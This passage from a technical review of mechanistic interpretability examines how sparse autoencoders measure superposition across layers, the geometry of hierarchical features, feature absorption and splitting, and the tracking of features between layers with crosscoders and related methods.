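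The right width to divide by is also unclear. *pythia-70m-deduped · 1-mlp-sm*, an entry on the SAE-hosting website Neuronpedia, describes a dictionary of the same size attached to this layer's MLP output. That output has 512 dimensions, but the MLP computes it from 2,048 neurons. Depending on which feature count and width we use, MLP 1 has from 2.7 to 20 effective features per unit of width. All of these ratios are above 1, which indicates superposition at MLP 1, but this conclusion still depends on how many latents are fragments of the same feature.

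The profile can't be a literal count of the features in each place, because the residual stream has fewer effective features than the MLP output. The stream accumulates what every layer writes, so it should hold at least as many features as the MLP output, unless features cancel. A few very active latents in the stream could explain its lower number, as in the example with 201 features, or the SAEs trained on the stream may miss weak features.

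The shape of the profile is probably more reliable than its height because all the SAEs have the same dictionary size, but they may still differ in sparsity and reconstruction quality. Bereska et al. repeated the measurement with different samples of text, but used only one SAE at each place in the model. Variation between SAEs could therefore create small rises and falls, which makes it harder to trust a profile with two rises and two falls across only six layers.

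The early peak is easier to believe than the second rise because it agrees with the sparse probing of Gurnee and colleagues, who also studied Pythia models. Both results suggest heavy superposition in an early MLP and less in the middle layers. The agreement is only partial, because Gurnee and colleagues studied the neurons inside the MLPs, while Bereska et al. studied what the MLPs add to the residual stream.

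### Intrinsic dimension

Bereska et al. also compare their profile with one that Ansuini and colleagues found for image classifiers. The 2019 profile shows intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations locally. A curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if it winds through a space with 512 dimensions. In the image classifiers, intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then fell.

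Similar shapes don't show that the two measures capture the same thing. Intrinsic dimension can't exceed the layer's number of dimensions, so it can't show that a layer has more features than dimensions. If the pentagon features vary in strength and only one is active at a time, the activations lie on five lines that start at the same point. The intrinsic dimension is then 1 almost everywhere, although there are five features. It would also be 1 almost everywhere for two perpendicular features that are never active together.

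The shapes aren't identical either, since the Pythia profile rises a second time, and the comparison is between a small language model and a set of image classifiers. Measuring both quantities on the same layers of the same model would show whether they rise and fall together across layers. Even then, intrinsic dimension describes the shape of the data in a layer, which may change with depth for reasons unrelated to overlapping features.

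### How hard is a layer to rebuild?

SAE quality also provides per-layer numbers. If one layer's activations are harder to rebuild from a few latents than another's, that layer might have more features in superposition.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, report a complete set of such numbers for a small eight-layer transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's medical record, such as a laboratory result or a prescription. They trained SAEs with identical settings at ten points along the residual stream, from the input to the final output. Each SAE had 3,072 latents for 384 dimensions, with exactly 16 active at a time.

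The explained variance was as follows, for outpatient records (INSPECT) and intensive-care records (MIMIC-IV):

| Point in the model | INSPECT | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.952 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.848 | 0.895 |
| 7 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| 8 | 0.857 | 0.886 |
| 9 (final output) | 0.860 | 0.884 |

In both datasets, explained variance declines through the first six points, with most of the drop in the first four. It then recovers by about one percentage point on INSPECT but keeps falling to the end on MIMIC-IV. Sainsbury and colleagues describe a U-shape in both datasets, with the worst reconstruction at point 6, but the numbers support this only for INSPECT.

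The perfect score at the input is probably due to the small vocabulary. The INSPECT version of the model has 220 types of event, so an SAE with 3,072 latents has more than enough to give each type its own. Deeper in the model, the activations also depend on earlier events, and there are far more possible contexts than latents.

Sainsbury and colleagues also doubled the dictionary at point 6 on INSPECT from 3,072 to 6,144 latents, which raised the explained variance only from 0.848 to 0.851. Doubling the number of active latents from 16 to 32 raised it to 0.939, and halving it to 8 lowered it to 0.671. The explained variance therefore depends mainly on how many latents are active at once. A layer with 40 perpendicular features active on every input would also be hard to reconstruct from 16 active latents, so low explained variance can occur without superposition.

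The same study has clearer evidence about the level of features. At the input, 46% of the latents responded to a single type of event, compared with 0.5% at point 6. The average number of event types per latent rose from about 3 to 30. But 92% of the latents at point 6 still had more than half of their activation in one clinical category, such as medication or laboratory results. The latents had become broader, at least in the events that activated them, and this would count as a rise in level whether or not the features overlapped.

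Individual latents also became less reproducible with depth. When the researchers retrained the SAEs from different random starting values, about 42% of the latents at the input had a close match in every run, compared with 21% at point 6 and 20% at the final output. The number of latents could still be stable across runs, but that would need a separate test.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues instead fixed the quality of reconstruction and adjusted the dictionary size and the number of active latents. These settings generally had to increase with depth until the last two layers. This method makes the layers easier to compare than fixing the settings does, but the two settings have different meanings. More active latents suggest that each image patch has more features, while a larger dictionary suggests that the layer has more features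 in total.

Open collections of SAEs make it easy to repeat these measurements on larger models. Their published settings, such as the 32,768 latents for MLP 1 of Pythia-70M, were chosen before training and are not results. Liu and Deng used such collections, but they report shares of latents, not numbers of features per dimension.

Reconstruction is hardest deep in the clinical model, while the number of effective features peaks early in Pythia-70M. These results can both be true of the same model, because a layer can have many features in total while few are active at a time. The number of effective features depends on how activation is distributed over a whole dataset, while reconstruction with a fixed number of latents depends mostly on how many features are active on one input. Measuring both at every layer of one model, and again with random weights, would show which of the two changes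 with depth because of training.

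## Do broad and specific features share dimensions within one layer?

The last of the three claims, same-level overlap, is that features mostly overlap with others of the same level. If level means breadth of category, "dog" should overlap more with "cat" than with "animal". Counting the features in a layer can't test this, because a count doesn't show which features overlap.

### The cost of overlap between a parent and its child

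Every image of a dog is also an image of an animal, so the broader feature (the parent) is active whenever the narrower one (the child) is. Suppose 10% of images contain an animal and 1% contain a dog. Two independent features with these frequencies would be active together in 0.1% of images, but "animal" and "dog" are active together in 1%. In general, if the parent has frequency P, the child is active together with it 1/P times as often as with an independent feature that also has frequency P.

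Broad and specific features would therefore interfere often if they shared a dimension. If "animal" and "dog" had opposite directions in one dimension, the activation for a dog would be 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for an image with no animal. The layer would miss every dog, whereas two independent features would cancel only when both happened to be active. This fits the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which gave correlated features perpendicular directions when it had enough dimensions.

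Overlap in the same direction does less harm, as with "December" and "Christmas". Let a and d be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose the activations are a for an animal that isn't a dog and a + d for a dog. If the dog direction is a + d, it raises the animal reading on dogs, which is correct. The error is in the dog reading, which is 2 for a dog but also 1 for a cat. A threshold of 1.5 still separates them. Reading along d alone gives 1 and 0, an equally wide gap, with less interference from other features because d is shorter than a + d.

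These activations can be described in two ways. In one, a dog activates both "animal" and "dog", whose directions a and d are perpendicular. In the other, it activates only "dog", whose direction a + d overlaps heavily with a. So whether broad and specific features share dimensions depends partly on whether "dog" means everything the network represents about dogs or only what distinguishes them from other animals.

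### Perpendicular refinements

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry that includes both versions of "dog". They start from the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token y by the inner product of the final activations and the token's unembedding vector g(y). They define a concept as a set of tokens, and call one concept subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's.

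They require a direction for "animal" to make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of "dog" and "cat". Adding αv to the activations changes the log odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by

α⟨v, g(y₁) − g(y₀)⟩

All animal words must have the same inner product with v. All other words also share a single value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of v so that its inner product with every animal word equals ‖v‖². This gives each concept's vector a definite length, so it makes sense to subtract one vector from another.

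Their main theorem concerns a parent vector p and a child vector c:

⟨p, c − p⟩ = 0

The difference c − p shifts the odds between dogs and other animals, and moving along p must not change those odds. To conclude from this that c − p and p are perpendicular, Park and colleagues use an inner product in which concepts that can vary freely are perpendicular. They estimate this inner product by whitening the unembedding vectors, that is, centring them and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

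The parent vector p and child vector c are not perpendicular. The theorem implies ⟨p, c⟩ = ‖p‖², so the cosine of the angle between them is ‖p‖/‖c‖. If the refinement c − p is as long as p, the cosine is about 0.71.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words had nearly equal readings. On the resulting vectors, category words held out of the fitting had readings close to 1, and random words had readings close to 0. The cosine between p and c − p was close to 0 across the hierarchy. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

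They also calculated the effect of adding the plant-to-animal direction to the activations. This changed the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second figure has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a particular pair of words often changed by a factor of three. The small average is also partly a result of the fitting procedure, which is designed to find directions along which animal words differ little.

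### Does the geometry reflect a hierarchy?

A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the same patterns appear almost everywhere, including in its plots of emotion words, nonsense categories and even untrained unembedding vectors. The post attributes them to whitening and to the number of dimensions, since random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

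High dimension alone doesn't explain the result for parents and children. If p and c were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p would be about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosine was far from zero.

Shared words are a better explanation. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular unit vectors, an invented category contains three of them, and a subcategory contains one of those three. If each concept vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then the category vector p and the subcategory vector c satisfy ⟨p, c⟩ = ‖p‖² = 1/3, so c − p is perpendicular to p even though the categories are meaningless. The post uses sums instead of averages, which makes ⟨c − p, p⟩ equal to −2 instead of zero, but its argument works once the vectors have the right length.

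In a reply, Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines and pointed to new ones. Randomly reassigning the vectors to words preserved the right angle as long as the child's words were a subset of the parent's. To remove this overlap constraint, the researchers estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosine then moved to roughly −0.2 for the reassigned vectors but stayed near zero for the real ones. Shared words would produce a value of about −0.2. If the word vectors are perpendicular, this sampling gives −0.24 when the child has half of its parent's words and −0.16 when it has a quarter.

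Park also disputed the emotion example, because the plot did not use an estimated vector for "joy". Using the post's word lists, he found a cosine of 0.68 between "sadness" and the difference between "sadness" and "joy", so the right angle doesn't appear for every pair of concepts.

The split test is good evidence that words in a real category share a component that random sets of words lack, but it doesn't show why. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry from the single assumption that words closer together in the WordNet tree appear near each other in text more often. In their model, the inner product between two word vectors depends only on the number of steps between the words in the tree, and falls exponentially with that number.

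They prove that the main directions of variation then separate broad categories before narrow ones. In a small tree of organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They also find this order in word2vec embeddings (word vectors that depend only on co-occurrence) and in Gemma's unembedding vectors, much more strongly than in a baseline with shuffled words. Their model also reproduces the near-zero cosine between p and c − p, although the angle isn't exactly 90° even without noise. The geometry can therefore arise without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

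Two other limits matter more for superposition. First, the right angles disappear under the ordinary inner product, and the whitening method works only at the model's output, so the results don't describe its internal layers. Second, 957 categories can fit in 2,048 dimensions without overlapping, so the test only shows how related concepts are arranged when there is room for all of them. Superposition is supposed to solve the problem of having more concepts than dimensions.

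### How a dictionary can hide the broad feature

Sparse autoencoders can be applied to internal layers, but their training objective can rearrange a hierarchy. The simpler change is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Splitting can remove the general latent, as in the earlier example where ten species latents each included the "animal" direction.

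In feature absorption, the general latent survives but has gaps. Return to the layer in which a dog produces a + d and any other animal produces a, and compare two dictionaries whose columns all have length 1. The first has separate columns for a and d. The second has columns for a and (a + d)/√2. Both rebuild the activations perfectly:

| | Other animal | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | a | a + d |
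| Separate dictionary: "animal" and "dog" latents | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing dictionary: "animal" and "dog" latents | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total | 1 | 1.41 |

A sparsity penalty on the total size of the latents therefore favours the absorbing dictionary by 0.59 on every dog. A cap on the number of active latents also favours it, because a dog uses one latent instead of two. The encoder can produce this pattern by computing the animal latent as ReLU(⟨a − d, h⟩), which is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Anyone who looks at the inputs that activate this latent will see cats, horses and birds, label it "animal", and probably not notice that dogs are missing.

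In this example the network has two perpendicular features and no superposition. The dictionary alone causes both the gap in the animal latent and the overlap between the two columns, which have a cosine of 0.71. Angles between an SAE's columns are therefore unreliable evidence about whether a network's broad and specific features overlap.

Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, produced absorption in a standard SAE trained on artificial data where child features occurred only with their parents. When a child was active, the parent's latent switched off. The SAE had exactly as many latents as there were true features, so a wrong dictionary size can't have been the cause.

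In real models, researchers usually test for absorption with spelling, since the first letter of a token is easy to check. "Begins with L" is the parent, and particular words that begin with L are the children. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied sparse probes to the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted a feature as split if giving the probe one more latent raised the probe's accuracy by more than a set threshold. In their example, a second latent raised accuracy sharply for "L" but barely changed it for "N". Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in SAEs that were wider or sparser.

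If a linear probe on the original activations detects the first letter of a word on which the general latent is inactive, the network contains that information and the dictionary has failed to assign it to the latent. But, as with the earlier probe for "red", the probe's success doesn't prove that the network has a general feature. The letter tests also don't show how often SAEs absorb categories of meaning, such as "animal".

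### Dictionaries that build in a hierarchy

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains nested sets of them together. Each set has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can without the latents outside it. Suppose the first and smallest set contains only the animal latent from the example. On a dog, the squared error of that set is ‖d‖² = 1 if the latent is active and ‖a + d‖² = 2 if it is inactive. The training loss therefore penalizes absorption in a way that a standard SAE's loss doesn't.

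In Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data, this was enough to prevent absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results on Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less splitting and absorption than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. According to the paper, though, the method doesn't fully solve these problems.

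The nested objective can also distort the broad feature. In the example, the best single direction for rebuilding all animals tilts from a towards d, because some of the animals are dogs. The tilt is about 32° if half of the animals are dogs and about 6° if a tenth are. Training on the larger sets should reduce it, but the general latent may still tilt towards its most common child.

The order of the latents doesn't necessarily follow a tree of categories either. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used a Matryoshka SAE with five nested sets and about 32,000 latents. Among the first hundred, they describe latents for broad topics such as people, scenery and emotions, but also one for possessive pronouns and two that are active on the first token of a text. These last three presumably come early because they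 help to reconstruct many activations, but they aren't parents of narrower categories.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the tree into the SAE itself. Their design follows the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which a child is its parent plus a refinement:

1. A top-level SAE selects 32 general latents.
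2. Each selected latent has a small SAE of its own, typically with 16 sublatents, which works in a space of only four dimensions.
3. This small SAE activates one sublatent, and its output is added to that of the general latent.

A sublatent can be active only if its parent is, so it can't absorb its own parent. One top-level latent can still absorb another, for example if "animal" and "dog" are both at the top level.

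They trained this design on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. The resulting SAE reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents, though it had more latents in total and could use up to 64 at a time instead of 32. It had less absorption on the first-letter test, and absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary became wider.

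The hierarchical SAE was also somewhat more consistent across languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 with the standard SAE. Some latents were still hard to interpret, and reconstruction was far from perfect.

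The hierarchies it finds are mixed. A general latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford. Divorce and engagement are associated with marriage, and Stanford is part of the Bay Area, but none of them is a narrower category of the general concept. The architecture gives every general latent sublatents regardless of the data, so their existence isn't evidence of a hierarchy in the network. Tests the architecture could have failed, such as the absorption test, are more informative.

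Matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse approximation, chooses the dictionary column with the largest inner product with the activations, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Each later latent therefore describes only what the earlier ones left over, which suits a hierarchy of refinements. If the dictionary has columns for a and d, the algorithm activates both latents on a dog. But if it also contains the absorbing column (a + d)/√2, the algorithm chooses that column first and leaves no remainder, so the animal latent stays inactive. Choosing latents one at a time doesn't remove the incentive for absorption unless training also rewards good intermediate reconstructions, as Matryoshka SAE training does.

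### DINOv2 and the ImageNet tree

ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, so the category tree provides a reference that doesn't depend on an SAE. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to judge the latents they found in DINOv2's class token. For each latent, they took the set of classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then calculated

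coverage = classes that activate the latent / all ImageNet classes in that category

They also measured how many steps up the tree the category lies. A latent that responds to every bird class and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it missed three of the 59 bird classes because more specific latents had absorbed them, its coverage would be 0.95.

Agreement with the tree increased across the layers compared. At layer 24 of 40, most latents responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. One exception responded to seven kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. Later layers had more latents with high coverage, and layer 36 had 90 that responded to several classes and covered their category completely. These included latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The paper's discussion mentions stronger alignment in early layers, but its results show the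 opposite.

The 90 latents are under 1% of the 12,288 in that SAE, but they are unlikely to be due to chance, even for the smallest categories. There are almost 500,000 possible pairs of classes, and few of them make up a complete category. Visual similarity is a more plausible alternative explanation, since whales look alike as well as belonging to the same category. Full coverage is also easier to reach for a small category than for a large one such as "bird", and one unrelated class can greatly lower the score. A latent for all 59 birds and one warship would have a coverage of only about 0.06, because the smallest category containing both includes most of ImageNet.

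The increase with depth may partly reflect the growing amount of information in the class token. The results suggest that a late layer can have latents for whole categories alongside latents for single classes, but coverage doesn't measure angles, so they don't show whether the latents' directions overlap.

### Which features overlap?

The clearest evidence about angles still comes from the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues found that the vectors of sibling categories, such as "mammal" and "bird", point in similar directions. This similarity disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among words, so it depends on meaning. Parent and child categories also have similar vectors, but some of that similarity remained after shuffling because the researchers estimated both vectors from many of the same words.

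If the proposed geometry holds exactly and the refinements of two siblings are perpendicular to each other, then

cos(dog, cat) = cos(animal, dog) × cos(animal, cat)

Both factors on the right are below 1, so "dog" overlaps more with "animal" than with "cat". When the refinements are as long as the parent vector, the cosine is 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "cat". This contradicts same-level overlap if "dog" means everything the model represents about dogs. If "dog" means only the refinement, it is perpendicular to both "animal" and the refinement for "cat", which doesn't support same-level overlap either. On this evidence, overlap depends more on how closely two concepts are related than on whether they are equally broad.

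It is much less clear how refinements from different families, such as the features that distinguish dogs from other animals and those that distinguish violins from other instruments, overlap with each other. These features rarely occur together, so they could share dimensions with little interference. To measure this in an internal layer, we would need the pairwise overlaps between features of known breadth, estimated by a method that doesn't itself mix parent features with their children.

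## Does a feature belong to one layer or to several?

The residual stream carries features forward, so SAEs trained on different layers may each learn the same feature. A feature that appears at layer 3 and survives to layer 20, for example, may get 18 latents, one in each layer's SAE. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. Two features are present in five successive layers, and the MLPs in the third and fourth of those layers combine them into a new feature, present in the last three. SAEs for the individual layers would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, although the model has only three.

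Separating what a layer adds from what it inherits requires matching latents across layers, and the available methods disagree about how many features persist.

### Latents that activate on the same tokens

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared neighbouring layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer. Over 10 million tokens, they correlated each latent's activations with those of every latent in the next layer. They counted a latent as passed on if at least one of these correlations was 0.95 or higher.

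One chain of latents for panic ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. Its automatic labels included "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. The latents were active on nearly the same tokens, although their labels suggest a rise in abstraction.

Such chains were common, but more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and this share rose to 80% in later layers. Some of this mismatch probably comes from the SAEs, because two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ in most of their latents, as they did in Sainsbury and colleagues' clinical model. The mismatch between two such SAEs would be a fair baseline for the mismatch between layers.

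Balcells and colleagues checked whether lost features were still in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE. If so, the next SAE's reconstruction error should point along the lost latent's direction whenever that latent was active. They found no sign of this, but the check would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

Some new latents resembled logical combinations of earlier ones. At layer 2, a latent for Estonia was active almost only when two layer-1 latents were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This pattern doesn't establish that the network computes an AND, because any narrow category can produce it. "Poodle" is active only when "animal" and "dog" are, even if the network detects poodles without using either. Other latents resembled an OR, such as one for "Life" that was active whenever either of two narrower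 latents for names containing "Life" was.

Latents could also become more specific within a few layers. One at layer 2 responded to evidence in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responded only to evidence in court. These examples don't show which latents cause which, and in the researchers' ablation tests, correlation between latents was only weakly related to causal effect.

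### Latents with similar directions

Comparing the SAEs' weights takes less compute because it requires no text. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the latents of different layers of Gemma 2 one-to-one to minimize the squared difference between their weights. They first rescaled each latent's weights by the threshold its input must exceed for it to activate, because activations grow with depth.

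Pairs of latents with similar weights tended to have similar descriptions. But in about the first ten layers, a language model rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAEs in these early layers, which vary widely in how many latents they activate at once. One-to-one pairing also matches every latent to one in the next layer, even if it has no equivalent there.

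In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one rule and looked for each latent's origin. For a latent in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, they found the most similar direction in each of three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. A match only in the previous layer's stream suggests that the current layer inherited the feature. A match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the current layer created it, and matches in both the stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer modified an existing feature.

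They then recorded which of these predecessors were active together with the latent. The pattern was unsettled up to about layer 5, where many latents had no active predecessor, and fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLPs and most came from the preceding stream. Removing the best-matching predecessor also switched off the later latent much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five best matches, so the matches reflect some causal influence.

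Turnover therefore seems highest in the late layers of GPT-2 small and lowest in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B, but the studies used different criteria for matching latents as well as different models. A correlation of 0.95 requires two latents to behave almost identically, while Laptev and colleagues only required the most similar latent to be active at the same time.

Other results also depend on the model and the method. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports substantially more matches with similar meanings than competing methods found, both between consecutive layers and between the first and last. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2% to 3% of latents in a model of gene activity in single cells had a similar direction in the adjacent layer.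 A figure for the share of persistent features is meaningful only if it is reported with the method used to match them.

The features that persist most clearly across a language model's layers may be low-level. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the descriptions of latents matched between layers 5 and 6. The descriptions had an average similarity score of 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions, compared with 0.16 for pairs with dissimilar ones. The pairs with very similar directions were overwhelmingly latents for single tokens, particularly names such as "Cruz" and "Matt". We would expect this if the residual stream carries word-level features past the layers that build more abstract ones, although one pair of layers can't show how far the word-level features persist.

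However, direction is a poor guide to which features influence each other. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M, looking for cases where a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the MLP output together predicted a latent in the later stream. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the later latent.

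In 38,125 combinations, the change was at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these (54% in a partial test on Gemma-3-4B), neither of the two contributing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one, and in 62% neither reached 0.4. Dissimilar directions are therefore weak evidence against a link. Similar directions are fairly good evidence of one, because when the MLP latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the later latent, removing it had a strong effect in 70% of cases.

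Some of the missed links may be less important than "strong" suggests. For a latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens, always at the same strength, two standard deviations over all tokens is only about 6% of that strength. The study also measures influence rather than persistence, and a latent can help activate another that represents something different.

### One sparse autoencoder for all layers

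In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream activations from all layers, treating each layer's activations as separate training examples. Because every layer shares the same latents, this approach avoids matching them between layers. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in all later layers.

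To test this, they treated a latent's activation as a distribution over layers and measured its variance in two ways. One used the activation summed over many tokens, and the other used the activation on a single token. Two invented latents in a 12-layer model show why both are necessary:

- The first is equally active at layers 4 to 10 on every token. Its variance is 4, whether we look at one token or many.
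- The second is active only at layer 4 on half of its tokens and only at layer 10 on the other half. Its variance is 9 over many tokens but 0 on any single token.

In Pythia models, a typical latent could appear at many layers, but on a particular token it was usually active at one or a few. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a latent was active averaged 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over many tokens.

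This result changes how we should interpret the earlier work on BERT, in which Yun and colleagues judged a factor's importance at each layer by its largest activations there. Those activations can come from different tokens at different layers, so a factor can stay important throughout the model without staying active on any one token.

Features may last for more than a layer or two even when individual latents do not. In a shared SAE, each latent has one fixed direction. If a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, the SAE needs several latents to represent it, and each will seem to switch off while the feature persists. The SAE also allowed only 32 active latents per token at each layer, so a feature's latent could become inactive when later layers wrote stronger features, even if the feature's own contribution to the residual stream was unchanged.

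Lawson and colleagues tested the first explanation with the tuned lens, a learned linear map from each layer's activations to the final layer's coordinates. On single tokens, latents became more spread out over layers. Over many tokens, they became less spread out, with a share of 37% to 41%, and the overall pattern stayed similar. Changing directions therefore seem to explain part of the result. They could explain more, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's predictions and may not align features that matter little for predicting the next token.

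### Crosscoders and drifting directions

A crosscoder allows a feature to change direction. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one set of latents:

z = ReLU(Σ U_ℓ h_ℓ + b), summing over the layers ℓ

ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ z + c_ℓ, for each layer ℓ

Each latent has one activation per token but a separate column in each layer's decoder matrix D_ℓ. The length of that column, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly the latent is present at layer ℓ, and the column's direction can differ between layers. The sparsity penalty adds up a latent's decoder norms over the layers. One latent spread over five layers therefore incurs the same penalty as five single-layer latents, but it leaves four latents free for other features.

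Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, so the layers must share a good deal of structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

In a random sample of 50 latents, most had a decoder norm that peaked at one layer and fell on both sides. In some the norm fell abruptly, but in many it fell gradually and remained substantial at most or all layers. The latents' decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even at layers where the norm remained high. This suggests that the layers do more than relay features along the residual stream.

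A second crosscoder covered the residual stream before an MLP and the output of that MLP. Its latents fell into three distinct groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For latents present in both, the direction before the MLP and the direction in its output were only weakly related on average. One apparent cause, then, is that the MLP writes many existing features back into the stream along new directions. Lindsey and colleagues present all of these results as preliminary, and they did not systematically check what the latents mean.

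If a feature's direction drifts from layer to layer, that would explain much of the disagreement between methods. Matching features by correlated activations can find a feature whose direction has changed, but methods that compare directions, or use one direction for all layers, may miss it.

Crosscoders have a limitation too. Each latent has only one activation per token, so its relative strength across layers is the same on every token. Suppose a feature appears abruptly at layer 5 on half of its tokens and at layer 9 on the other half. A crosscoder with one latent for this feature would give it an intermediate norm at layers 5 to 8, as if the feature formed gradually. The results of Lawson and colleagues suggest that such differences between tokens may be common.

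### Features that several layers compute together

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for cross-layer superposition, in which units in several layers jointly represent or compute a feature. To illustrate, suppose a toy network has many on-off inputs, each rarely active, and has to compute the AND of every pair. A single MLP can do this with far fewer neurons than pairs, because each neuron contributes to many ANDs.

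We could scatter those neurons at random over ten MLP layers, reserving one part of the residual stream for the inputs and a perpendicular part for the results. Nothing an MLP writes could then affect what later MLPs read, so the ten small MLPs would together compute exactly what the single large one did.

In this network, the neurons for a typical AND are spread over many layers. On average, only 40% of them have contributed after the fourth MLP, so an SAE trained there would probably find partly computed ANDs. Someone who studied only one MLP's neurons would miss most of the computation, and a measure of superposition that treats each MLP separately would miss features that the network as a whole computes reliably.

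Real transformers might do something similar if they have more layers than a computation has steps, since neighbouring layers could then work almost in parallel. Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring middle layers often does little damage, which fits this idea but doesn't show that those layers compute the same features.

A feature's persistence across layers isn't by itself evidence of cross-layer superposition. One neuron in layer 2 could write a feature that the residual stream carries through ten more layers, without any of them helping to compute it. Gradual formation over several layers is more suggestive, because the ANDs in the toy network grow in the same way. But a feature could also seem to form gradually if one layer computes it fully and later layers amplify it, as Lindsey and colleagues point out.

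Removing the first layer's contribution to the feature could distinguish between these two explanations. Layers that only amplify the feature will then add less to it, while layers that compute it in parallel, as in the toy network, will add the same amount because they read the original inputs.

The theory is also less developed for several layers than for one. Shi and colleagues found no published limit on how many features several layers can represent jointly. The single-layer limits still apply to the residual stream at any one point, so the finished ANDs in the toy network must fit into the dimensions reserved for them.

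### Similarity scores depend on how features overlap

Researchers also compare whole layers or networks without extracting features. One common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), calculates the inner product between the activations for every pair of inputs within each representation, then correlates the two sets of results. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related, and a third method uses linear regression to predict one representation from the other.

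Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what these scores measure when activations are sums of feature directions. For uncorrelated features with equal variance and a large number of inputs, RSA and linear CKA both approach

Σ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ G′ᵢⱼ²), summing over all pairs of features i and j

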